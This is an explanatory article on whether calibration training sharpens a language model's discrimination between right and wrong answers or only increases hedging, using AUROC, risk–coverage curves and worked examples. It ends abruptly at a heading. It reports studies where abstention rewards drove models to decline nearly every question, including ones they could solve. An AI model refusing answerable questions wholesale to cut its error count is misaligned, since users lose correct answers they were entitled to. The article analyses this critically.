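# Does calibration training improve a language model's discrimination between its right and wrong answers, or only make it hedge more?

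## What can change when a model is trained to express doubt?

A language model will usually answer a factual question, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Calibration training is a loose name for methods that try to make them easier to tell apart. Some teach the model to state how likely each answer is to be right, while others teach it to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. A model trained this way often expresses more doubt than before, but the doubt may fall mainly on the wrong answers or on right and wrong answers alike.

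Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model writes next to its answer. Abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), also counts refusals of harmful requests and half-refusals that go on to offer a guess, but the narrower sense is enough for questions that have a right answer. The threshold is the confidence below which a model, or its user, withholds the answer. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, so raising the threshold never increases it. The hedging rate is the share of questions on which the model abstains or states confidence below a fixed level.

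Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, about three in four of the answers it marks 75% are right. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence or abstention separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, treat these as distinct facets of self-assessment, and a model can have one without the other. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a respondent who marks every right answer 100% and every wrong one 99%. The respondent discriminates perfectly, because a threshold between the two numbers removes every error, but is far too confident in the wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes the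 reverse case, a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

### What the training rewards

Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly train reasoning models using a version called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores responses only on correctness. A lucky guess therefore gets the full score, and "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

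A confidence reward also scores how well the model's stated confidence matches whether its answer is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use one that penalizes confident wrong answers and unconfident right ones. For any given answer, the model earns the most reward on average by stating that answer's actual chance of being right.

An abstention reward, such as the one proposed in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), scores a right answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer. Under such a reward, a model gets a higher expected reward by abstaining when its chance of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on how heavily the reward punishes errors.

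Better discrimination raises either reward, but so do simpler changes. An overconfident model can earn more confidence reward by stating lower confidence in every answer. When the penalty for errors is large enough, a model can earn more abstention reward by declining more questions, even if it chooses them at random.

### Two hills and a line

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, helps picture the difference. It plots a model's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong answers as two separate hills. The hill of right answers usually sits further toward high confidence, but the two overlap because the model is confident in some wrong answers and unsure of some right ones. Steyvers and Peters plot the hills for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on multiple-choice questions and find only modest separation. The probability that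 a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one was 0.778 (the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance).

The model withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes both wrong and right answers, in proportions determined by how confidence is distributed within each group. In the standard vocabulary, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) sets out, sensitivity is the separation between the two distributions and the criterion is the position of the threshold. In signal detection theory, changing the penalty for errors shifts the criterion but does not affect sensitivity.

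If a model learns to state lower confidence in all its answers without changing their order, the effect is the same as raising the threshold below which answers are withheld. For a threshold to catch more errors without withholding more right answers, the confidence scores of right and wrong answers must overlap less.

There is some evidence that language models behave roughly this way. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with an extra option to abstain. The model's confidence in the first round, measured by the probabilities it assigned to the options, predicted its abstentions in the second. It shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose, and was equally likely to do either at a confidence of about 77%.

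They also directly raised or lowered the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by adding a pattern to its internal activations. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence the most and on 7.0% when they raised it the most. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered was 59.2% in the first case and 53.7% in the second, so abstaining far more often raised accuracy by only 5.5 points.

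### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and training changes none of its answers. (Real training usually changes some answers too, which complicates every comparison.) Before training, the model, called Model A here, states 0.95 confidence in 70 answers, of which 48 are right, and 0.85 in the other 30, of which 12 are right. Its average confidence is 0.92 but its accuracy is 0.60, so it is badly overconfident. Real models can also rely on a few confidence levels. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of stated confidences on a 0–100 scale fell on just three round numbers.

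Training could turn A into any of the other three models below. Every model except D uses a confidence threshold of 0.5 to decide which answers to withhold. D withholds 30 answers at random, so its counts are averages.

| Model | Confidence it writes | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 on 70 (48 right), 0.85 on 30 (12 right) | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
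| B | 0.70 on A's 70, 0.40 on A's 30 | 70 | 22 | 12 | 69% |
| C | 0.80 on 60 (48 right), 0.30 on 40 (12 right) | 60 | 12 | 12 | 80% |
| D | none used | 70 | 28 | 18 | 60% |

Model D's hedging gives no information about which of its answers are right. It withholds right and wrong answers in the same 60:40 ratio in which it produces them, so the remaining answers are no more reliable than before.

Model B hedges using discrimination the model already had. It sorts the answers into the same two groups as A and changes only their confidence labels. The new labels are much better calibrated, since 0.70 and 0.40 almost match the groups' real accuracies of 69% and 40%. But someone using A's output could have withheld the same 30 answers, and ended up with the same 22 errors, by setting the threshold at 0.9 instead of 0.5.

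Model C discriminates better between right and wrong answers. Its right answers split as they did in A, with 48 labeled high confidence and 12 low. Of its 40 wrong answers, 28 are labeled low, compared with 18 in A. If C withholds its low-confidence answers, it gives 12 wrong answers. No threshold on A's or B's confidence produces this result, because those models give 40 wrong answers if they answer everything, 22 if they withhold their low-confidence answers, and none only if they answer nothing.

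### Why counting errors or abstentions is not enough

With the threshold at 0.5, wrong answers fall from 40 to 28, 22 or 12. The size of the drop depends partly on how many answers the model withholds, so it doesn't by itself show how much the model has learned about its own errors. Withholding 45 answers at random would leave 22 wrong ones on average, as many as B gives, and withholding 70 at random would leave 12, as many as C. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, also point out that random withholding lowers the rate of wrong answers "without improving a single decision". They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the second might be just as accurate as the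 first if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

The abstention rate is no better a measure, because B and D both withhold 30 answers. It can also change a lot without any training. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve checkpoints of small open models with a prompt that stated a threshold. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise it.

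Training experiments have produced something close to D, or worse. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a small model that abstained on 2% of held-out problems before training. After training with a heavy penalty for wrong answers, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewards for abstaining often drive models to abstain on every question, which reduces their error count to zero.

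Less extreme results call for a comparison with blind withholding. When Kumaran and colleagues made GPT-4o choose an answer every time, it was wrong on 36.3% of questions. With the abstain option, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, it was wrong on 13.4% and abstained on 56.6%. That looks like a large improvement. But withholding the same share at random would have cut errors to about 15.8%, so most of the drop needed no self-assessment. (No training took place here; the prompt alone produced the change.)

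Other results clearly beat chance but leave the main question open. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applied an abstention reward to two models on multiple-choice medical questions. At one reward setting, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it abstained on 41.0% of questions. If it abstained on almost nothing before training, random withholding would have left about 19% wrong, so this was not D. Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct abstained on every question at the same setting. The Qwen figures don't establish whether training made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones or taught it to act on a sense of difficulty it already had, because they don't measure how well the original model's confidence would have picked out the same errors.

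*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes closer, because it tested its model both with and without permission to abstain. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and these were mainly ones it would otherwise have answered wrongly. This is further evidence against D. The paper's explanation is that the starting model could already express uncertainty and the reward drew on this ability. If that is correct, the result fits B rather than C.

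Claims about C therefore need more evidence than a falling error rate. Wei and colleagues report that wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% on one benchmark, and they credit their gains to the model better recognizing the limits of its knowledge. They may be right, but the drop can't establish this. Right answers also rose from 48.8% to 56.6% in the same comparison, so some of the improvement may come from better answering rather than better abstaining.

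### What the difference means for a user

Someone who relies on D loses 18 right answers and has just as much reason as before to doubt each remaining one. Wen and colleagues call needless refusal over-abstention. D's refusals reduce the number of wrong answers only because D answers fewer questions.

B helps users who take confidence scores at face value. With A, they would act on answers scored 0.85 that are right only 40% of the time. Servajean and Servajean write that poor calibration leads the user to misread the confidence score, while zero discrimination makes the score uninformative. B prevents the misreading, but it adds nothing for a user who has already learned to discount A's scores. A developer could also have obtained the same labels without further training, by remapping A's 0.95 to 0.70 and its 0.85 to 0.40.

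The difference between B and C matters when a task requires a minimum accuracy. Suppose a clinic or a law office can use a model's answers only if at least 75% are right. C can meet that standard while answering 60 out of 100 questions. B's most confident answers are right only 69% of the time, so B cannot meet the standard by answering only when it is more confident, however well calibrated it is.

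## What does AUROC reveal about a change in confidence?

Model B changes Model A's confidence values but keeps their ranking, so a measure that distinguishes B from C must depend on the ranking and not on the values themselves. The usual choice is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half.

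Papers on language models usually cite *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* by Hanley and McNeil (1982) for this pairwise interpretation. It explained the measure to radiologists and credited the underlying result to earlier work on signal detection. In its main example, one reader rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal CT scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each normal scan with each abnormal one gave 2,958 pairs. A pair scored one point if the abnormal scan had the higher rating, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. The total was 2,642 points, or 0.893 of the maximum. For a language model, right answers replace the abnormal scans and stated confidence replaces the rating.

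### Counting the pairs

Model A's 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 right–wrong pairs. In 864 of them (48 × 18), the right answer has confidence 0.95 and the wrong one 0.85. In 264 (12 × 22), the confidences are reversed, and the remaining 1,272 pairs tie. Each tie counts as half, so A's AUROC is (864 + 636) / 2,400, or 0.625.

| Model | Right answer higher | Tied | Wrong answer higher | AUROC |
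|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 864 | 1,272 | 264 | 0.625 |
| C | 1,344 | 912 | 144 | 0.75 |
| D | 504 | 1,392 | 504 | 0.5 |

(Model D writes no confidence, but answering and abstaining can serve as two confidence levels once someone has graded the withheld answers.)

AUROC is also the area under a curve, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains for model confidence. If we accept every answer at or above a confidence threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of right answers accepted, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted. At a threshold of 0.9, these rates are 80% and 55% for A. If we plot that point with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and join it by straight lines to (0, 0) and (1, 1), the area underneath is 0.625. For C, the rates are 80% and 30%, which gives an area of 0.75. For D, both rates are 70%, so the point lies on the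 diagonal and the area is 0.5.

### Lowering every confidence

If training applies the same strictly increasing function to every confidence, the answers keep their order from lowest to highest confidence, and ties remain ties. Each of the 2,400 pairs scores the same as before, so AUROC can't change.

The step from A to B is a remapping of this kind, and so is a downward shift. If A subtracted 0.3 from every confidence, its average would fall from 0.92 to 0.62, close to its accuracy of 0.60. With a hedging threshold of 0.6, its hedging rate would rise from zero to 30%, but its AUROC would still be 0.625. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) chose AUROC in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* because the confidence a model reports is often on the wrong scale even when the ranking of its answers by confidence is informative.

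The function must be strictly increasing. If A's confidence were 0.60 for both of its groups, every pair would tie and AUROC would drop to 0.5.

If a model gives the same answers after training but its AUROC differs, the training did more than shift its confidence. If its answers changed and its accuracy did too, AUROC may have changed for that reason. The ranking can also change while AUROC stays the same, because gains on some pairs of right and wrong answers can cancel losses on others.

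AUROC also can't replace a calibration measure. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways of estimating confidence on about 347,000 responses. Classifiers applied to the response text had the best AUROC, 0.672. A different family of methods had the best expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins), 0.148.

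### When a model writes 95% almost every time

Ties in confidence pull AUROC toward 0.5. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the share where the right answer gets higher confidence and the share where the wrong answer does. If 90% of pairs tie, AUROC must therefore lie between 0.45 and 0.55, whatever the model encodes internally.

Some models come close to this. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683 and depended mainly on the few answers with confidence below 95. Cacioli argues that the models have information about individual questions that their stated confidence doesn't convey.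 He cites the finding that harder questions received lower confidence (a correlation of 0.50), but he averaged confidence across the models first, so this is only indirect evidence about any one of them.

Larger models also rely on a few confidence values, but this lowers their AUROC less. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found this pattern in all six of its main models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Even so, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across the six, so a handful of values can rank answers fairly well if the model doesn't give nearly every answer the same one.

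A model can therefore gain AUROC by using more distinct confidence levels. Model E, a hypothetical version of A, splits A's 70 high-confidence answers using a signal that A already had but didn't express. It gives 46 of them a confidence of 0.97 (36 right) and the other 24 a confidence of 0.93 (12 right), and keeps 0.85 for the remaining 30 answers (12 right). Its AUROC is 0.69, compared with 0.625 for A. This is a real improvement for anyone who reads the stated confidence, but the model is reporting more of what it already encoded and has learned nothing new about its errors.

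Adding a little random noise to each of A's 0.95s and 0.85s would leave its AUROC about the same, because the right answer would get the higher number in about half of the formerly tied pairs, and AUROC already gives half a point for each tie. Noise would raise the score if the formula gave ties no credit. The definition printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence. Under that definition, A scores 0.36, and the same noise would raise its score to about 0.625. The code behind the paper's scores may treat ties differently from the printed formula.

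The treatment of ties can noticeably change the AUROC. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) measured confidence on 50 grade-school math problems by how well several sampled answers to the same problem agreed. Correcting the AUROC for ties raised it from 0.870 to 0.919 with four samples and from 0.926 to 0.945 with eight. A reader could easily mistake the 0.049 increase for an effect of training, even though the answers and the confidence were the same.

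#### The choice of scale

Dai and Wang also varied the scale on which models state confidence and measured discrimination with meta-d', a signal-detection measure for which higher is better. GPT-5.2 scored 1.84 on the usual 0–100 scale, 1.92 on a 0–20 scale and 1.38 on a 60–100 scale. The much smaller Qwen3-30B scored 1.22, 1.34 and 0.85 on the same scales. All seven models in the scale-length comparison scored higher with 0–20 than with 0–100, and all scored lowest with 0–5. Task accuracy stayed stable across these lengths, so the differences come from the stated confidence.

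The drop on the 60–100 scale is harder to interpret. Dai and Wang rescaled every confidence to run from 0 to 1 and counted it as high if it exceeded a fixed cutoff, such as 0.9. A stated 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale, which is above that cutoff, but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, which is below it. A model that wrote 95 on both scales would therefore switch from high to low confidence without any change in how it ranked its answers. This may account for part of the measured drop, and the effect on AUROC could be larger or smaller.

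Changing the confidence scale can even make a model's answers less accurate. When Cacioli replaced the 0–100 scale with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", accuracy fell to 4.2% or lower in five of the seven models. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use the same scale and prompt both times, count ties as half, and report the share of pairs that tie.

Training may still have only taught the model to use more distinct confidence values. To address this, researchers can give the original model a finer scale without training it. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, do this by weighting each possible digit of the confidence by the probability the model gave it. A model that writes "95" but gave 8 almost as much probability as 9 for the first digit then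 gets a lower score than one that gave 9 nearly all the probability. On four classification datasets, Qwen3-32B wrote at most 12 distinct confidences per dataset, while the weighting produced at least 630.

Average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a coarse scale also lowered the area only modestly: the five categories gave 0.893, and a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. If a trained model's AUROC exceeds the original's by much more than a finer scale would add, the finer scale alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

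### Easy and hard datasets in one test

Suppose the 100 questions come from two datasets of 50, an easy one where the model gets 45 right and a hard one where it gets 15 right. Before training, the model states the same confidence on every question, so its AUROC is 0.5. After training, it states 0.9 confidence on every easy question and 0.3 on every hard one.

It is now perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC on the mixture is 0.81, better than Model C's. But within each dataset every pair still ties, so AUROC there is 0.5. Of the 2,400 pairs, 1,650 contain answers from different datasets, and in 1,575 of these the right answer gets higher confidence only because the model's confidence differs between the datasets. A user who asks only hard questions gets a confidence of 0.3 on every answer.

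Pooling can also hide good discrimination. Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.6 to right answers and 0.5 to wrong ones in the easy dataset, and 0.9 and 0.8 in the hard one. It separates right from wrong perfectly within each dataset, but its pooled AUROC is 0.34, worse than chance, because wrong answers to hard questions get higher confidence than right answers to easy ones. A training method that corrected only the difference in confidence levels between the datasets would appear to improve discrimination greatly.

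Computing AUROC within each dataset and then averaging prevents both errors. Del and colleagues do this for 17 tasks, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues similarly average over datasets. The separate figures are also useful because an average can hide large differences. For confidence stated once per question, Del and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.574 on law and 0.792 on business, but 0.685 for the humanities as a whole.

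An equal-weight average gives small tests as much influence as large ones. The math average in Del and colleagues' study includes a competition set with only 60 problems, so its estimate is far less stable than those for the sets with more than 1,300. A single dataset can also mix subjects. The law and business questions both come from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, and an AUROC computed over the whole benchmark would partly reward a model for recognizing the subject. Where a dataset has subject labels, it is safer to compare right and wrong answers only within the same subject.

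### Grading only the answered questions

After abstention training, only the questions the model still answers have answers to grade. If the model abstains well, AUROC on those questions falls, because abstaining removes the errors that were easiest to spot and the remaining errors look more like the right answers.

Model C's AUROC over all 100 answers is 0.75. If it withholds the 40 low-confidence answers, the other 60 all have confidence 0.80, so every pair ties and AUROC falls to 0.5. Model E's AUROC falls from 0.69 to 0.65 when it withholds its lowest-confidence group. A comparison restricted to answered questions would show a loss of discrimination in both cases, even though each model ranks its answers exactly as before and the answers it withholds contain a larger share of errors than the rest.

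A forced-answer pass, a test run in which the model must answer every question, makes it possible to grade answers the model would otherwise withhold. AUROC can then be computed on the same questions before and after training. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a similar design but doesn't train the models. They first answer every question, then may abstain in a second phase, and they abstain on 6% to 83% of questions depending on the condition. For each confidence score, the paper computes two AUROCs on the same questions, one for whether the first answer was right and one for whether the model later abstained.

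The paper's title states its conclusion that confidence is more closely related to the decision to commit to an answer than to correctness. High agreement between a model's confidence and its abstentions therefore doesn't show that either tracks its errors, and any report of an AUROC should specify which outcome confidence is being used to predict.

Some trained models only abstain and state no confidence. A forced-answer pass allows AUROC to be computed from their abstentions, as for Model D, but hedging more can change this two-level AUROC even when the model's confidence ranks its answers the same way. If Model E abstains on its 30 least confident answers, the AUROC of its abstentions is 0.625. If it abstains on its 54 least confident, the AUROC is 0.675. Answers on the same side of the threshold are tied, so most of the ranking is lost and the AUROC depends on where the threshold falls.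 A fair comparison would set the original model's threshold so that it withholds as many answers as the trained model, then compare how many errors each withholds.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

Splitting a test by subject removes only the broadest differences in difficulty. Within any subject, some questions look harder than others, and a model can reach a high AUROC by lowering its confidence on those without using any information about its own answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, trained models to predict from the question alone whether they knew the answer, a task that leaves this possibility open. The models did this well and partly generalized to new tasks, although their calibration was worse there.

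If confidence only reflects difficulty, another model should be able to supply it just as well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Llama3-70B was trained to predict from the question whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained in a similar way to predict Llama3-70B's success, was right 78.2% of the time. The paper concludes that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

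These two numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. A predictor that always expected a correct answer would have scored about as well as either model. Two predictors can both score that well without having learned much about difficulty or anything else.

Xiao and colleagues have better evidence from a second comparison, in which the predictor also saw the answer. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did itself, which they attribute to Qwen knowing more of the answers. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the past successes and failures of eight models. Its AUROC for predicting correctness on MMLU was 0.265 higher than the AUROC of Llama3-70B's own confidence. Training on graded answers gave the smaller model an advantage, but a model can clearly predict another model's errors well without access to that model's internal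 state.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Masked by Consensus* why self-knowledge might go unnoticed in such tests. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict from the question whether a given model would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations and others read a different model's. The two kinds performed about equally on the full test sets, except for one of the three models on factual questions. But the two models being compared were both right or both wrong on roughly 75% to 80% of questions, and on those questions a signal about one model's success also predicts the other's.

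Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. For factual questions, probes of the model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For math there was no advantage. This suggests a small amount of real self-knowledge about facts, which a probe can find without the model being able to state it.

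Much of a model's AUROC can come from differences in difficulty between questions, as Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They used successive saved versions, or checkpoints, of three open models in training. As a control, they attached an early checkpoint's confidence, unchanged, to a later checkpoint's answers to the same trivia questions. That confidence can't reflect anything the model learned or forgot in between, yet its AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.85. The later checkpoints' own confidence, measured by how consistently they gave the same answer, had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90.

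They then restricted the test to questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and the other incorrectly. On this contrast set, the borrowed confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because each question's confidence value is counted once for a right answer and once for a wrong one. The checkpoints' own confidence scored between 0.73 and 0.82.

Even these scores need correcting, because later checkpoints are right more often. A method that gives every answer from a later checkpoint higher confidence, regardless of the question, scores between 0.63 and 0.78. Wang and colleagues therefore also compare the two checkpoints' confidence on each question, giving equal weight to questions the model learned to answer correctly and questions it stopped answering correctly. On this measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the checkpoints' own confidence scored 0.26 to 0.36.

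A calibration experiment can use this design because it already has versions of the model from before and after training. The questions that only one version gets right form a contrast set. The correction matters here too, since a model that hedges more after training is less confident in all its answers, which would affect results on an unbalanced contrast set. If training changes few answers, the set may be too small to use. An alternative is to sample several answers to each question from the trained model and compare confidence only between right and wrong answers to the same question. Confidence that depends only on the question then always has an AUROC of 0.5.

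A high score on that test may still come from checking the answer rather than from self-knowledge. Wang and colleagues ran the predictor released by Xiao and colleagues on their own contrast sets. For the smallest model, Olmo 3 7B, it matched a method trained directly on the tested checkpoints. It fell further behind on Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, where it could less often answer the questions correctly itself. Crediting a model with knowledge of its own errors requires its confidence to beat an outside predictor of similar ability trained on the same graded answers.

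## What do risk–coverage curves show about a model that abstains more?

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks its answers by confidence. A user who withholds the low-confidence answers also needs to know how many of the remaining answers are wrong. Selective risk is the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong, and coverage is the share of all questions that it answers. Selective risk usually falls as coverage falls, so a low selective risk means little unless the coverage is also reported. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold for answering changes.

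The trade-off between risk and coverage predates language models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) credits Chi-Keung Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, with formalizing it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies it to neural networks and describes an abstaining system as a classifier that produces an answer and a selection function that determines whether to give it. Calibration training can change either part.

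### Building the curve

A risk–coverage curve ranks a model's graded answers from most to least confident, then plots selective risk for the first answer alone, for the first two, and so on. If four answers, in that order, are right, wrong, wrong and right, selective risk is 0 at 25% coverage, 1/2 at 50%, 2/3 at 75% and 1/2 at 100%. The value at 100% coverage never depends on the ranking, because it is the model's overall error rate.

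Drawing a risk–coverage curve requires a rule for answers with tied confidence. Model A uses only two confidence levels, so its thresholds give only two points, 31.4% risk at 70% coverage (22 wrong answers out of 70) and 40% risk at full coverage. The usual way to fill in the rest of the curve is to assume random selection among tied answers. A's risk then averages 31.4% at every coverage up to 70% and rises gradually to 40% at full coverage. If the code instead breaks ties by position in the file, reordering the dataset can change the curve.

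| Model | Its own coverage | Selective risk there | Selective risk at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% | 31.4% |
| B | 70% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 27.1% |
| D | 70% | 40% | 40% |

### Moving along a curve and moving the curve

B and C both look better than A when each model is judged at its own coverage. But B's point lies on A's curve at a threshold of 0.9, so training that turns A into B only moves the model along its existing curve.

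C's point lies below A's curve. At 60% coverage, C has a risk of 20%, compared with 31.4% for A and B, so the curve has shifted down. D's point lies above A's curve. A would have made fewer errors than D by withholding its 30 least confident answers, so D's abstentions are worse than abstentions based on A's confidence.

The models have to be compared at matched coverage, meaning that each answers the same share of questions. To reach 70% coverage, C must give 10 of the 40 answers it marked 0.30, chosen at random. On average 7 of those are wrong, for a total of 19 wrong answers out of 70, or 27.1%. If all ten happened to be wrong, C's risk would equal B's. On a test this small, the average over many random tie-breaks is the only sensible figure to report.

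C's advantage over B also depends on the coverage. It is 11.4 percentage points at 60% coverage, 4.3 points at 70% and zero at 100%, where both models answer every question and each gets 40 wrong. A paper that reports only one matched coverage should therefore explain its choice. The trained model's own coverage is a natural choice because it requires no tie-breaking for that model.

Models can also be compared at the same risk instead of the same coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes between minimizing risk at a given minimum coverage and maximizing coverage at a given maximum risk. At a maximum risk of 35%, B can answer 80 of the 100 questions and C about 86. This comparison suits someone who has a fixed limit on errors and wants to know how many questions the model can answer within it.

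#### Two matched comparisons

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of abstaining on math problems at equal abstention rates. Its method uses a probe of the model's activations to estimate, while the model is still writing, how likely the final answer is to be right. If the estimate falls too low, the model stops and abstains. When each method abstained on 90% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the reported accuracy of Phi-3's remaining answers was 64% with the probe and 34% with the other methods. For Qwen2.5, it was 91% with the probe and 75% with the best alternative.

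Without abstention, Phi-3 got 16% of the problems right and Qwen2.5 got 43%. Withholding responses at random would have left those figures unchanged, so even the weaker methods discriminated well. Because both models got more than 10% of the problems right, a perfect ranking would have reached 100% accuracy at 10% coverage. The gap between 75% and 91% can't come from abstaining more, because coverage is the same. However, this result is for one extreme setting, in which each method withholds nine responses out of ten.

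Two methods can be compared without matching their coverage when one has both higher coverage and lower risk. Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B trivia questions and filtered its answers in two ways. One filter used the original model's estimated probability that its answer was true, calibrated on held-out questions. The other used a selector, a small addition to the same model, trained on 8,000 graded answers. Averaged over two thresholds and three training runs, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%.

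Per 1,000 questions, the original filter gave about 156 right answers and 46 wrong ones, while the selector gave about 264 right and 45 wrong. On a curve where risk rises with coverage, answering more questions would have meant a higher risk. Here risk fell as coverage rose, which is good evidence that the curve itself moved, unless the original filter made more errors among its most confident answers than among the next ones. Both filters judged the same answers from an unchanged model, so the gain came from a better selection function.

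### The area under the curve

Papers often reduce the curve to one number. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) proposed the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. For the four answers above, it is the average of 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, or 0.417. It is 0.329 for both Model A and Model B, and 0.247 for Model C.

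Even a perfect ranking can't bring AURC to zero if the model makes mistakes. Let *r* be the error rate at full coverage. A perfect ranking puts every right answer first, so risk is zero until coverage reaches 1 − *r*. After that, every further answer is wrong. The area under this best possible curve is approximately

*r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*),

which is 0.094 for an error rate of 40%. Geifman and colleagues subtract this from AURC and call the result the excess AURC, or E-AURC. They wanted a measure that would allow comparisons between problems of different difficulty. In their example, an image classifier had a risk of 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 at half coverage, while a perfect ranking would have had zero risk up to 71% coverage.

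#### Accuracy mixed with ranking

AURC's main flaw for judging calibration training is that it falls just because a model gets more questions right. Model G, for example, answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly and assigns its confidence at random.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 0.625 | 0.329 | 0.235 | 0.17 |
| C | 60% | 0.75 | 0.247 | 0.153 | 0.14 |
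| D | 60% | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.306 | 0.20 |
| G | 80% | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.10 |

(AUGRC, in the last column, is a newer alternative explained below. D's values rank its answered questions above its withheld ones.)

G has no discrimination, yet its AURC is better than C's. E-AURC, which subtracts the best possible area, ranks G below C but still above A, even though A's confidence is informative and G's isn't. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier papers that found the same dependence on accuracy. So if calibration training also makes a model more accurate, a drop in AURC or E-AURC can't be credited to better self-assessment.

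#### A few confident errors

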